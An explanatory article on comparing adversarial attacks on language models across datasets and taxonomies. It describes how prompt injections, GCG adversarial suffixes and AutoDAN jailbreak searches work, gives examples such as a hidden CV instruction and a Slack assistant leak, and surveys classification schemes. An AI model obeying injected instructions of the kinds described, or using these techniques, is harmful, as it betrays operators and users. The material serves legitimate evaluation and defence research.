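# Standardising adversarial attacks on language models across datasets, and why attack taxonomies differ between domains

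## Attacks on language models and the parts of a test

An adversarial attack on a language model is an input built to make the model do something it should not, such as give out dangerous instructions, leak a private file or rank a weak job applicant first. Researchers have published hundreds of attack techniques, which are named, repeatable ways of changing a model's input. They test models with these techniques to estimate how easily a real attacker would succeed. Applying a technique to one prompt or document produces a single input, called an attack instance. Results from different tests can seldom be compared, because two groups may use the same technique under different names, try it on different documents and count success by different rules. Standardising attacks means agreeing on enough of these choices to make results from different datasets comparable.

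### What a model reads

An application sends a language model one stretch of text and gets a continuation back. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a study that maps prompt injection, splits that text into three parts: a system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions for the application; a user message; and data, which covers retrieved documents, web pages, emails and the output of tools. Model vendors rank these parts by authority. The system prompt outranks the user message, and a web page has no authority, so the model should use the information in it but not follow any instructions it contains.

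Models learn that ranking in training, but nothing in their design enforces it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares the problem with SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack on databases in which text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a command. Developers can prevent SQL injection completely, because a database engine can accept commands and data separately and never execute the data. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the tokens before it, whoever wrote them. David C gives the example of a recruiter's tool that asks a model to score CVs. An applicant hides a line in the CV that tells the model to approve it, and the model may treat the line as an order.

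Developers do mark the boundaries with labels that show where the user's message or a tool's output begins. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much those labels affect the way a model represents text internally. They trained small classifiers on the model's internal activations, using identical web text under different labels so that the classifiers could learn only the labels' effects. They then put an entire conversation about gardening under the user label. Style outweighed the label, as passages that resembled the model's own private reasoning still registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85%, and as user text with only 2%. Such confusion between roles also predicts successful attacks. In 1,000 attempts to make a tool-using model leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the confusion was lowest to 70% where it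 was highest.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) accordingly treats labels and delimiters as good engineering practice but not as a security boundary. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that a model cannot perfectly prevent injection if it represents instructions and data in a shared space with no enforced separation. The proof rules out only perfect prevention, so how rare successful attacks can become has to be measured.

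### Jailbreaks, injections and changed wording

A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to produce content its safety training should make it refuse. In a prompt injection, attacker text overrides the instructions of an application or a user. The injection is direct if the user types it, and indirect if it arrives in a document, a web page or a tool's output. Damianakis and Psounis point out that jailbreaks and injections overlap, but neither category contains the other. Getting a translation tool to write computer code is only an injection, because it breaks the developer's rules but no safety rule. If someone coaxes forbidden content out of a model with no system prompt, there are no instructions to override, so the attack is only a jailbreak. A harmful request that an attacker plants in an email for an AI assistant to read can be both.

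*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) traces an older line of research to the discovery in 2014 that small, optimised changes to an input can make a neural network give a wrong answer. With text, the attacker misspells a word or swaps it for a synonym, and a classifier that had marked a film review as negative now marks it as positive, though a person would read both versions the same way. The altered text contains no instructions. Success is also easy to check, at least in principle, because the label should change while the meaning stays the same.

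### The four parts of an attack

Suppose a town council publishes a report on its parks and includes an instruction for any AI system that summarises the report to mention the duck pond. A resident who wants to know about the budget asks an AI system for a summary, and the summary mentions the duck pond. The instruction is an indirect prompt injection, even though it does no harm.

The request is what the attacker wants the model to do, here to mention the pond. The construction is how the sentence tries to get the model to comply. It could be a bare command, give a reason (the council's editor would like it), or imitate the format of a notice from the application itself. Delivery is how the sentence reaches the model. It could be in the body text or a footnote, on page 2 or page 90, in a PDF or a web page, and in black type or white type that a person would not see. Whether an injection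 is direct or indirect is also part of delivery. The search method is how the attacker found the wording. A person may have written it by hand, another model may have proposed and revised it, or a numerical optimiser may have assembled it token by token.

These parts vary more or less independently, though an optimiser tends to produce strings that no person would write. If a tester moves only the council's sentence to a footnote and the pond appears more often, the tester has evidence that the placement matters. If the tester also rewrites the sentence as an official notice, either change could explain the increase. Published labels often specify only one part, which is one reason why a single attack has many names and why taxonomies compete.

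### The parts of a test

Damianakis and Psounis write the attacker's problem as a search for the text *x* that maximises

Pr[Judge(*R*, *O*) = true]

where *R* is the response that the model gives with *x* in its context and *O* is the attacker's objective. The probability is there because a model samples its words, so an input that fails once may work the next time. Nobody can search all the candidates: with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are about 10^250 strings of 50 tokens. A test estimates the probability from a tiny sample, and the estimate depends on how the testers take it.

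Testers first need a dataset. For jailbreaks it contains seed prompts, which are plain harmful requests, and for injections it contains host documents, each with an ordinary task for the model. The attack turns this material into attack instances. The model's settings include its system prompt, its numerical precision and any filters around it. The testers also fix the number of attempts and choose a judge, which is the person, rule or model that decides whether an attack succeeded. The attack success rate is the share of attack goals that the judge counts as met, under a stated rule for counting attempts. Changing any of these parts can change the reported rate, sometimes enough to reverse the ranking of two models.

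Changing the dataset can change the measured success rate of an attack. The security firm Gray Swan runs a benchmark of indirect injections from public competitions. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against the model Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, later reported on Claude Fable 5.1, it gave Opus 5 a rate of 4.8% on the same benchmark, which now had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. The later run also switched on filters that hand some requests to an older model, so the dataset may not be the only reason the rates differ. A reader who saw only the two rates might conclude that Opus 5 had grown weaker. Small datasets also add sampling error. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, calculate that 75 successes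 on 150 prompts give a 95% interval from 41.7% to 58.3%, and they cite evaluations with as few as 40 prompts.

A stronger attack can make a much larger difference than that. For coding tasks, Anthropic used an automated attacker from Gray Swan that had been trained on the same 40 scenarios as the test. It succeeded in 9.26% of its attempts on Fable 5.1 and 2.68% on Opus 5. On the same scenarios, a version with longer and more varied training succeeded in 56.87% of attempts on Fable 5.1 and 90.93% on Opus 5, which made Opus 5 look much less robust than Fable 5.1 instead of more robust. Spreading an attack over several turns of conversation similarly changes how models compare. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* gives success rates for 15 commercial models. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from 2.7% with single messages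 to 24.7% over several turns, while the rate for Amazon's Nova Micro fell from 64.9% to 30.9%.

Settings are easier to overlook. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack, a numerical search for a string to append to the prompt, on one older open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Five set-ups that a careful researcher might choose, with small differences in message format, token filter and precision, gave success rates from 71% to 85%. Without a system message, the rate was 47%. In a commercial product, even which model answers is a setting. During Anthropic's test with the weaker coding attacker, safety filters passed 95% of the answered requests for Fable 5.1 to the older Claude Opus 4.8. None of the attacks worked on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, so every successful attack was against the older model. The 9.26% therefore describes the product, and most of Opus 5's apparent lead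 came from the same filters.

Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success. In that coding test, the attacker had 200 tries at each scenario. It succeeded in 9.26% of tries, but got through at least once in 31 of 40 scenarios, or about 78%. Which figure matters depends on whether a real attacker could keep trying without anyone noticing.

The judge also affects the measured success rate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checks automatic judges against human labels on 6,642 model responses. In one comparison, the highest reported success rate was for best-of-N, an attack that tries many small variations of a prompt and keeps whatever works. After a correction for the judge's false alarms, best-of-N had the lowest rate, since each extra response gives the judge another chance to mark a harmless response as harmful. The study's main finding, that judges do little better than a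 coin flip, needs some care because the human labellers saw only responses that one automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. The researchers expect that people would agree with most of that judge's safe verdicts, which the sample leaves out. Still, Beyer and colleagues ran two widely used judges over more than five million responses without any such filter, and the success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks.

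### Why image classification standardised earlier

Research on images went through a similar muddle and came out of it sooner. Schwinn and colleagues recount that later tests broke most of the new defences of the preceding decade, often with attacks that already existed when the defences appeared. Agreement was possible because the problem had a clear shape. An image classifier gives one label, so an attack succeeds if the label is wrong, and nobody has to interpret anything. The attacker may also change the picture only a little. Formally, the altered image *x′* must stay within a fixed distance of the original *x*:

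*d*(*x*, *x′*) ≤ *ε*

A common choice of *ε* lets each pixel value change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Testers could also check their own work by loosening this bound until the attacker could swap in a different picture. Every defence should fail at that point, so one that held suggested a fault in the test.

*RobustBench* (2020) built on this. It runs a fixed suite of attacks, AutoAttack, against image models under the same bounds, and its leaderboard covers more than 120 models. Because developers could tune a defence to the fixed suite, RobustBench also invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, which are revised to counter a particular defence. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objects that simple detectors catch AutoAttack's altered images almost every time at the usual bound, so the attack would rarely get through in practice.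 This is a serious objection to the test's realism, but it matters much less for comparability, since models on the leaderboard all faced the same test.

Researchers have not agreed on a limit for how much an attack on a language model may change a text. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which describes a toolbox for jailbreak tests, gives the main reason. An attacker can write nearly anything to a chatbot, so a limit on distance from some original text would exclude attacks that people use. The number of changed letters or words is also a poor measure of change in meaning, since adding "not" can reverse a sentence. A limit looks more feasible for injections into documents, because the change can be measured from the original document, but one added sentence barely changes a long contract and makes up most of a text message. The toolbox measures effort instead of distance. It records queries, elapsed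 time and computing operations, and separates the effort of finding an attack from the effort of sampling responses. Researchers can then see the budget for each attack, but they still have to decide how large a budget is fair.

The goal is also vaguer, because people disagree about which responses are harmful and developers set different rules for their models. For example, Schwinn and colleagues note that some models have no restriction on reproducing existing text, so they fail a copyright test without any attack. An overall score then mixes the developer's policy with the model's resistance to attack.

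### What a shared standard would let a reader do

Some comparisons are possible even without an agreed bound. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), an announcement from a research nonprofit, describes a test of four models under identical conditions. FAR.AI combined more than 60 published jailbreak techniques into 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided attacks per model. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a risk domain, such as cybersecurity. It found 448 for Grok 4.5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap can therefore be attributed to the models and their safeguards, though a different search method might find universal jailbreaks for the two models that had none.

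A shared standard would let readers interpret tests by different groups in the same way. Someone comparing success rates on medical records and résumés could look up what each attacker asked for, where the text sat in the document, how many tries the attacker had and who judged the result. If only the documents differed, the gap between the rates would be evidence that the documents affected them. If the judges and the number of tries also differed, the reader would know to rerun one of the tests before drawing any conclusion.

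## Matching attack names and dataset labels

Two papers report the same attack technique if they change the model's input by the same procedure, whatever they call it. Researchers have no shared register of attacks, so a procedure can have dozens of names, and the same name can refer to unrelated procedures. Labels for harmful requests are similarly hard to match because each dataset categorises harm in its own way.

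### Merging names across 932 papers

In May 2026, a team of researchers published an attempt to merge the attack names used across research on language-model security. They had a model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read 932 papers from a public database of this research. For each named attack, it recorded the name, a description, an example and whether the paper presented the attack as new or took it from earlier work. They told it to skip defences, metrics and umbrella terms such as "adversarial attacks". It recorded 6,366 mentions of attacks.

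The team then reduced the mentions to 2,521 groups. Simple rules put names in lower case, joined their words with hyphens and removed abbreviations in parentheses, so that "Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG)" and "greedy coordinate gradient" became identical. Spelling rules cannot match either name to plain "GCG", so the team also wrote more than 50 clusters of aliases by hand. If a program treats "gradient-based attack" as another name for GCG, it may put every other gradient-based attack in the same group. The team therefore added rules that stop a category from absorbing its members.

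Finally, the team sorted the groups into a tree whose leaves are 507 specific types of attack. A program looked for a leaf with an identical name, then one with a similar name. If neither search worked, Gemini read the description and chose a leaf, with instructions to match by mechanism rather than name. It could also answer that the item was not an attack or that no leaf fitted. This process matched 2,360 groups to leaves. The team reviewed the other 161 by hand and dropped them as non-attacks or outside the study's scope.

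### GCG and the text it produces

GCG appears under 29 names in 376 papers, or four in ten of the corpus. Zou and colleagues introduced it in 2023 to find an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens that an attacker adds after a harmful request. *AutoDAN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains that the method picks a random position in the suffix in each round. It then shortlists replacement tokens using the model's gradients, which estimate how a change of token would affect the output, and calculates the exact effect of the shortlisted tokens. The aim is to make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing, and the finished suffix usually looks like gibberish.

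GCG is a search method, and the suffix it produces is a piece of attack text. The team recorded them separately whenever a paper mentioned both, because the same optimiser can produce a jailbreak or a prompt injection, and a suffix can be reused without running the optimiser. One tester may run the search on the model under test, which requires access to the model's internals, while another may copy a published suffix, which requires only a chat window. If both write that they "used GCG", their success rates are for attackers with very different resources. The separation is hard to maintain, and the team's own sample entry for GCG lists "universal adversarial suffix" as an alias for the method.

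Even when two papers both ran GCG, they may have used different forms of it, with very different success rates. *AdvPrompter* (2024), which introduces a rival attack, tests two forms of GCG on older open models. One optimises a new suffix for each request, and the other optimises a single suffix for many requests. On Vicuna-7B, individual suffixes succeeded on 99.1% of the training requests at the first attempt, and shared suffixes on 55.2%. On Llama 2 7B, the rates were 23.7% and 0.3%. A count of papers that use GCG should merge the two forms, but a comparison of success rates should keep them separate.

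The tree of attack types has a similar weakness, because sixty of its leaves are catch-alls that each hold ten or more distinct techniques. The leaf for altered images holds 126, and the one for GCG holds 67, of which 27 were new when their papers appeared. The team recommends splitting the GCG leaf, for example to separate searches that use the model's attention. Until someone splits these leaves, two attacks on the same leaf may be the same technique or only related ones, and readers have to compare their descriptions to find out.

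### How far to trust the counts

Two experts checked 200 cases in which Gemini had chosen a leaf from a description. They judged 184 of the choices (92.0%) correct, with a 95% interval from 87.4% to 95.0%. Of the 16 errors, 12 put an attack in the right branch of the tree but on the wrong leaf, two put it in the wrong branch, and two concerned things that were not attacks. Accuracy was lowest for attacks that extract private information, with 11 of 15 correct.

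The experts agreed with each other less than this figure suggests. Working separately on 115 items, they chose the same leaf for 70.4% of them. The usual way to report such agreement is Cohen's kappa:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. With 507 leaves to choose from, chance agreement is close to zero, so kappa is also 0.70. It rises to 0.84 on the coarser grid of 24 cells that the team used to check what benchmarks cover. In 29 of the 34 disagreements, one expert accepted the program's leaf and the other wanted a more specific one. One expert accepted 92% of the program's choices and the other only 72%, so the headline accuracy depends heavily on how strict the reader is. The choice of model matters too. When Claude Opus 4.6 classified the same 200 attacks with the same instructions, it picked Gemini's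 leaf for 63.0% of them.

These figures concern the sorting into leaves, not the earlier merging of names. Some evidence about the merging comes from the team's manual review of 76 doubtful claims of novelty. In many of these, several papers claimed to have invented the same attack. In 16 cases the methods were different but were grouped together because of their names. Five others were rediscoveries, in which researchers had presented a known attack as new without citing the original.

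Gemini also missed nine of the 85 attacks that an expert found in 13 papers. All nine were little known. The corpus itself contains only eight of the 26 attack papers within its scope that an independent survey cites, though it covers the techniques from the other 18 through papers that cite them.

The counts are good enough to show that GCG appears throughout this literature under many variants of its name, but they are too rough to establish how many techniques exist. The team treats 2,521 as a count of identifiers. It thinks the tree, where 401 leaves hold attacks from the corpus, gives a closer estimate of the number of techniques.

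### One name for several attacks

Unrelated methods with the same name are harder to catch, since a program that compares spellings will merge them without warning. In October 2023, two teams each published an attack called AutoDAN. Both names refer to DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a family of hand-written prompts in which the user asks a chatbot to play a character with no restrictions.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, start from a hand-written jailbreak prompt and produce new versions with a genetic algorithm. A language model first rewrites the prompt to create varied versions. The program scores each version by how likely the target model is to begin its answer by agreeing. It keeps the best versions, exchanges sentences between others, and swaps in words that did well in other versions. Zhu and colleagues need no existing jailbreak, because their method writes a suffix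 from scratch, one token at a time from left to right. It weighs how much each candidate token helps the attack against how naturally it reads. Both methods produce readable text, which can pass filters that catch GCG's gibberish. Zhu and colleagues cite the genetic algorithm as concurrent work but do not mention that it is also called AutoDAN.

Later papers use the name "AutoDAN" for either method. *AdvPrompter* uses the token-by-token method as a baseline, while *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024), a study of a model that generates suffixes, uses the genetic algorithm, so comparing the two baselines would mean comparing different attacks. *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues, 2024) tests both and calls them AutoDAN-1 and AutoDAN-2 to tell them apart. On the older model Vicuna-7B, with one minute of computing per prompt, the genetic algorithm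 succeeded on 10% of requests and the token-by-token method on 20%. On Mistral-7B, the ranking depended on the time allowed. The token-by-token method led by 68% to 54% after one minute, but the genetic algorithm led by 82% to 80% after two.

Later papers have also used the name AutoDAN. *AutoDAN-Turbo* (2024) describes a system of several language-model agents that discovers and accumulates attack strategies, and calls it "fundamentally different" from the genetic algorithm. *AutoDAN-Reasoning* (2025) extends that system, so the newest AutoDAN has little in common with either of the original two attacks.

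Papers also disagree about what access an attacker needs to run the genetic algorithm. *AutoDAN-Turbo* classes it as white-box, meaning the attacker can see inside the model. Zhu et al. and Sadasivan et al. class it as black-box, meaning the attacker can only send queries and read the answers. The scoring step suggests something in between, because the attacker needs the probabilities that the target model gives to particular words, but not its gradients. *AdvPrompter* calls this level of access "graybox", which fits better here than either usual label.

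To match a reported attack, a reader should therefore go back to the paper that introduced it and check what the search starts from, what access it needs, what kind of text it produces and which variant the testers ran. Citations help, but they need checking too. The pipeline used to build the 932-paper corpus recorded original sources for borrowed attacks. When its developers checked 100 of these sources, they found 72 correct, 14 ambiguous and 14 wrong. Many of the wrong ones credited the first academic paper to study an attack that had come from an online community. A catalogue that keeps each paper's own name for an attack beside the merged name lets later readers undo a bad merge.

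### Merging labels for harm

Labels in datasets of harmful requests describe what the attacker asks for, not how the attack works. Among three of the most widely used datasets, AdvBench (2023) has no categories, HarmBench (2024) has seven and JailbreakBench (2024) has ten. HarmBench has a category for harassment and bullying, and JailbreakBench has one for harassment and discrimination. If attacks on a model succeed at different rates in these two categories, the difference could come from the model or from how each dataset defines its category.

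To allow comparisons across the datasets, *UnifiedBench* (de Sá, de Senna and colleagues) maps all three onto seven categories: physical harm, cybercrime, exposure and privacy, disinformation, toxicity, compliance, and illegal activities. The merged set has 810 requests.

| Source | Harmful requests in the source | Categories in the source | Requests in the merged set |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | none | 520 |
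| HarmBench | 510 | 7 | 200 |
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 10 | 80 |
| Newly written | – | – | 10 |

Existing labels with a direct counterpart were renamed to match it. Two annotators read the remaining requests, including all of AdvBench, and assigned each to the most specific category that applied. They used "illegal activities" only as a last resort, because nearly every request involves something unlawful.

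In their mapping, de Sá and colleagues sort requests by how compliance would cause harm and ignore the setting in which the harm occurs. They therefore broke up JailbreakBench's categories for economic harm and government decision-making, which they regard as settings. This is a loss for some users, such as a public agency testing a tool for handling benefit claims. The agency would want a success rate for requests about government decisions, which the new labels no longer provide.

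They also merged copyright violations, sexual content and illegal activities because all three test whether a model refuses on legal or normative grounds. The merged label hides differences in developers' policies, such as the lack of copyright restrictions that Schwinn and colleagues noted in some models. The merged set contains no requests from HarmBench's copyright category, because it uses only that dataset's 200 "standard" requests, which exclude copyright.

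The merger also drops JailbreakBench's 100 benign requests, which match the harmful ones by topic. Testers use them to detect models that refuse too much. Without them, a model that refused every request would get a perfect score.

The new compliance category covers requests that break an operator's rules without being dangerous in themselves, such as getting a shop's chatbot to discuss competitors. These cases are closer to prompt injection than to jailbreaks. The source datasets had too few examples, so de Sá and colleagues wrote ten. They tested two small models on ten requests from each category, without applying any attack technique. Human reviewers found violations in 10% of each model's responses overall and in 40% of the responses to compliance requests. The researchers conclude that safety training protects operators' rules less well than it prevents conventional harm. That may be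 right, but the 40% is only four responses out of ten, with a 95% confidence interval from about 17% to 69%, and the sample must have drawn heavily on the requests that the researchers wrote themselves.

The sources also overlap. JailbreakBench took 45 of its 100 requests from AdvBench or from HarmBench and a related competition, but de Sá and colleagues removed only 20 as duplicates. The other 25 may come from material that the merged set leaves out, or they may be reworded versions that remain as near-duplicates. AdvBench also supplies 64% of the merged set's 810 requests, so an average over all of them would mostly reflect AdvBench.

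De Sá and colleagues report success rates by model and category, but not by source dataset. A breakdown by source would show whether a model's weakness on cybercrime, for example, appears in both AdvBench and HarmBench. The common labels were meant to allow this comparison, and other researchers could make it because the merged set records each request's source. If they also restored each request's original label beside the new one, they could check how much of any difference between the datasets comes from the relabelling.

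## Choosing how to classify attacks

After merging the names, researchers still have to classify several hundred attacks. A taxonomy sorts them by a single property, called its axis. The council's sentence about the duck pond could be classified by delivery as an indirect injection, by request as an attempt to steer a summary, or by construction as a plain command, and all three would be correct. Published taxonomies disagree mainly because their makers chose different axes to suit different users.

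### How 44 schemes sort attacks

In October 2026, Damianakis and Psounis compared 44 taxonomies, standards and sets of labels for prompt injections and jailbreaks. They tried to place all 1,488 categories from these sources in PIAtlas, their own taxonomy, which sorts injections only by how they are constructed. They could place 779. The other 709 described something else, such as the attacker's goal, the channel, the stage of an operation or the access the attacker needs.

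Some categories mix two properties, so the split is less clean than it appears from these figures. For example, a 2023 jailbreak study has a category for attacks in which a model invents a disguise for a harmful request. This category covers both the attack's construction (the disguise) and a search method (having a model invent it). The 779 include mixed categories like this one.

Schemes that do cover construction divide it differently. The HackAPrompt competition produced a list of 29 techniques, while the Open-Prompt-Injection benchmark has five. A 2026 survey puts most hand-written attacks under "manual template". *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2026) sorts jailbreaks by mechanism into seven families: impersonation, persuasion, privilege escalation, cognitive overload, obfuscation, goal conflict and data poisoning. Persuasion and obfuscation have close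 counterparts in PIAtlas, but the seven families do not match its six classes one to one.

Two teams that both sort attacks by construction could agree on where to draw the lines between categories. If one team sorts by goal and the other by construction, they can't convert the list of goals into a list of constructions, because an attacker can pursue almost any goal with almost any construction. A catalogue that needs both therefore has to record the goal and the construction of each attack.

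### What NIST, MITRE and OWASP sort by

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy mainly to give other standards a common vocabulary. The latest final edition is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025). For systems that make predictions, such as image classifiers, NIST lists evasion attacks, which alter an input to cause a wrong output; poisoning attacks, which tamper with what a system learns from; and privacy attacks, which extract information. For systems that generate text or images, it adds misuse. Damianakis and Psounis say the taxonomy classifies attacks by the attacker's objective and capability. Vassilev, a co-author of the edition, said in a presentation that its new index lets people cite a particular attack or defence precisely, and that companies could build compliance-checking products on it.

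On 9 November 2026, NIST released a draft of the next edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026), which is open for comments until 18 December. The draft classifies attacks in one hierarchy by the type of machine learning, the stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. According to a NIST bulletin (2026), it focuses on agents, systems that use tools and act over several steps, and has a separate index of attacks on them. The draft uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the 2025 edition uses "AI", so software that matches terms between the two editions will need to account for the change.

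ATLAS, a knowledge base for security teams from the US research nonprofit MITRE, sorts attacks by tactic and technique. A tactic is what an attacker is trying to achieve at one point in an operation, such as getting in or taking data out, and a technique is a way of achieving it. An attack can therefore appear under several headings, which suits an investigator who has to reconstruct a sequence of events. ATLAS also holds case studies, including one on the discovery in August 2024 that instructions planted in a public Slack channel could make Slack's AI assistant leak data from private channels.

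The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes a top ten of risks in applications built on language models, to help developers decide what to deal with first. Prompt injection has ranked first in every edition since 2023. The 2026 edition, dated 4 August, weights votes at 75% and incidents at 25%, so a risk's rank depends mostly on judgement and does not measure how often attacks occur. OWASP's entry on prompt injection distinguishes attacks by delivery, spread and encoding.

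In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) explain why such lists work well for risk registers and audits but poorly for building tests. Many different prompts share a label such as "policy evasion". If a model fails on that label, developers cannot tell whether an encoded request or a role-play got past the safeguards, so they do not know what to repair. Maple and colleagues describe both NIST's and OWASP's schemes as sorted by harm, whereas Damianakis and Psounis give different axes. The descriptions of OWASP's scheme differ partly because Maple and colleagues had the whole list in mind, while Damianakis and Psounis looked only at its entry on prompt injection.

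### The six classes of PIAtlas

Damianakis and Psounis derive their classes by holding the attacker's request fixed, for example that an email assistant send meeting notes to an outside address. They then ask which other parts of the injected text the attacker could change to make the model comply. They describe the model's handling of the text as six decisions: what the text says, who it comes from, how the instruction ranks against others, whether there is a good reason to comply, what situation the request belongs to and what form the answer should take. Each decision depends on a different part of the text, and each part gives one class.

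| Class | Part of the text that changes | When an annotator assigns it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | The text gives a command, cancels earlier ones, adds a step to the user's task or stresses its own importance |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | The text imitates a trusted format, such as a role label, an earlier turn or a tool's output |
| Obfuscation | How legible the text is | The instruction keeps its meaning but is encoded, misspelt, reworded, split up, translated or buried in noise |
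| Social engineering | The reason to comply | The text makes a claim in prose about the speaker or the real world, such as authority or urgency |
| Scenario framing | The situation | The text gives the model a role, mode, fiction or game, or claims that its environment has changed |
| Output coercion | The form of the response | The text dictates an opening, format or length, or forbids refusal |

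The classes are divided into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. Annotators decode any hidden text first, because the other tests need readable words. They then check for structural spoofing, output coercion, scenario framing and social engineering, and finally for instruction manipulation. Even a bare command counts as instruction manipulation, so every injection belongs to at least one class.

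The label goes on the shortest stretch of text that changes one part, and short rules settle the common doubtful cases:

- A claim of authority made through a fake system label is structural spoofing, and the same claim in prose is social engineering.
- A role given to the model is scenario framing, but a person who claims a role is using social engineering.
- Arguing the model out of a refusal is social engineering, while simply forbidding one is output coercion.
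- Asking the model to translate the harmful part is instruction manipulation. Writing that part in another language is obfuscation.
- White text on a white page is a matter of delivery, because the model receives ordinary words. Invisible characters that reach the model count as obfuscation.

The gibberish suffixes that GCG produces usually count as obfuscation, while GCG itself is a search method and has no place in PIAtlas.

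Damianakis and Psounis also set conditions for adding and merging classes. A new class must work through a part of the text that no existing class covers, and must not be expressible as a technique of an existing class. It must also recur in at least three independent public sources or disclosed incidents, and be targeted by a different kind of defence from the other classes. Two classes should merge if models turn out to read the parts of the text they work through in a single decision, or if one class can absorb all the other's techniques without changing how they work. Attacks that escalate gently over many turns, for example, do not need a new class, because PIAtlas treats the gradual commitment as social engineering and the division into turns as delivery.

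### How reliably annotators can apply the classes

Claude Opus 5.5 labelled 8,663 attack templates, which are attack texts with the specific request removed, and quoted the words behind every label. The first author then labelled 300 of them without seeing the model's labels. Damianakis and Psounis report the match as a score that pools all the labels:

*F* = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

where *TP* counts the labels that both gave, *FP* those that only the model gave and *FN* those that only the human gave. The score was 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques. The model and the human gave identical sets of classes to 87.3% of the templates, but identical sets of techniques to only 56%. The second figure is much lower than the score of 0.92 because many templates combine several techniques, and one disagreement is enough to spoil the match.

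The boundary rules worked well. Damianakis and Psounis chose four boundaries in advance, such as the one between stressing an instruction and inventing a deadline, and found only two templates that the model and the human placed on opposite sides. When the researchers used the human labels to correct their estimates of how common each class is, no estimate changed by more than 7.3 percentage points.

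However, the human annotator was one of the two people who wrote the rules, and no second person labelled the sample. The scores show that a model can apply the rules much as one of their authors does, but not that two outsiders would agree. The two experts who checked the merged attack names disagreed on about three items in ten, though they had far more types to choose from. Counts of PIAtlas classes look dependable enough for comparing datasets, but comparisons that depend on a single technique require rechecking the quoted words.

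### The MLCommons jailbreak taxonomy

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, needed a taxonomy for a different job. It wanted to choose attacks for a test, make sure that no kind was missing and report a success rate for each kind. MLCommons (2026) calls the taxonomy "the backbone of benchmark construction". It covers only jailbreaks that a user types as a single message, and sorts them by how the prompt gets past the safeguards. There are four families:

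- Perturbation changes the wording of a request but keeps its meaning, for example with typos, synonyms or paraphrase.
- Encoding abuse changes how the text is represented, for example with ciphers, invisible characters or data formats.
- Overt carriers try to override the rules openly, often with a persona or a ready-made template.
- Composition and ordering depends on arrangement, such as a harmful request inside harmless material or in fragments for the model to join.

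*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) divides attack families into eight categories and seventeen mechanisms. The categories include role-play and template jailbreaks, wrappers and schemas, and content framing and deception. Most attacks in the first two would fall into the single PIAtlas class of obfuscation.

To build the taxonomy, Maple and colleagues searched for attacks published from 2015 to 2025, drafted a tree and tried to place the attacks in it. They revised the tree until every attack fitted exactly one mechanism, without catch-all categories, and every mechanism had at least one real example. Later editions may add mechanisms but should not change what the higher categories mean. Otherwise, a model's score could improve from one year to the next only because someone had reclassified the attacks.

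The taxonomy's central rule is to give each attack one label, for its dominant mechanism. If a prompt combines several mechanisms and none clearly dominates, it is excluded. Maple and colleagues want independent annotators to reach the same label from explicit rules. Outsiders cannot fully check this for the benchmark, because MLCommons keeps the chosen attacks secret so that developers do not train against them. The benchmark covers all eight categories but not all seventeen mechanisms, so a category's result may be based on only one of its mechanisms.

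The taxonomy also mixes axes in places. Maple and colleagues put "algorithmic prompt-search procedures" under composition and ordering, and computer-optimised changes of wording under perturbation. Both descriptions concern how someone found the text, but a person could write the same text by hand, and an annotator who sees only the prompt may be unable to tell the difference.

Both teams conclude that no earlier scheme met their needs. Maple and colleagues list six requirements and find that none of eight earlier schemes meets more than three, while their own meets all six. Damianakis and Psounis find that each of the closest alternatives to PIAtlas, including the MLCommons taxonomy, lacks at least one of its properties. These comparisons show what each team wanted, but they provide little evidence about which taxonomy is better, since each team judged the others against its own requirements.

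### One label or several

Giving each attack one label makes counting simple. The categories' shares add up to 100%, each success counts once, and a benchmark can include equal numbers of each kind. If a prompt could belong to three categories, a small set of prompts would look more varied than it is. Two categories that shared many prompts would also tend to have similar success rates, even if one mechanism were more effective than the other.

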